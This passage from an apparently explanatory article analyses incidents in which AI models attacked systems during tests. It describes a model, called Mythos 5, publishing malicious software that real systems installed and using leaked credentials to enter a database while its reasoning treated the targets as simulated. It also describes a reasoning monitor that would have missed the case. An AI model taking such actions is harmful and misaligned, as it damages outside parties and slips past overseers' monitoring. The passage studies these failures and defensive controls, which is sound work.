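The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If training on insecure code makes the Assistant resemble a villain, developers can change what the examples imply about its character, and inoculation prompting shows that this works. The July attack may need a different remedy. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks and so favoured reasoning that reached convenient conclusions, but they lacked the training records to check. Anthropic had those records and found no single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement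 learning, but they did not become more frequent as training continued. Adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

Whether an act would recur outside tests depends on how often its trigger occurs there. Users of a chatbot don't normally begin its private reasoning with a confession, so the paperclip goal is unlikely to appear in ordinary use. Anthropic argues that the attacks in its own incidents are also unlikely in ordinary use, because users don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its released models have safeguards that were missing in the tests. But part of the July trigger is common, because people often give agents hard tasks, sometimes with instructions that accidentally rule out the intended solution. Models also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI reported signs of this in 0.76 per cent of the internal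 traffic it examined, which could still be many cases in a large company.

The harm an act does depends on what the model can reach and whether anyone stops it. In July, a careful maintainer rejected the malicious code. In one of the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and it used login details leaked by one of them to enter a company's database. In both cases its reasoning described the targets as simulated, but this did not protect the company.

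The same description can even increase the harm by misleading the people and programs that watch for it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the September case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught it. AISI has since committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. This will protect outsiders regardless of what part the model is playing.
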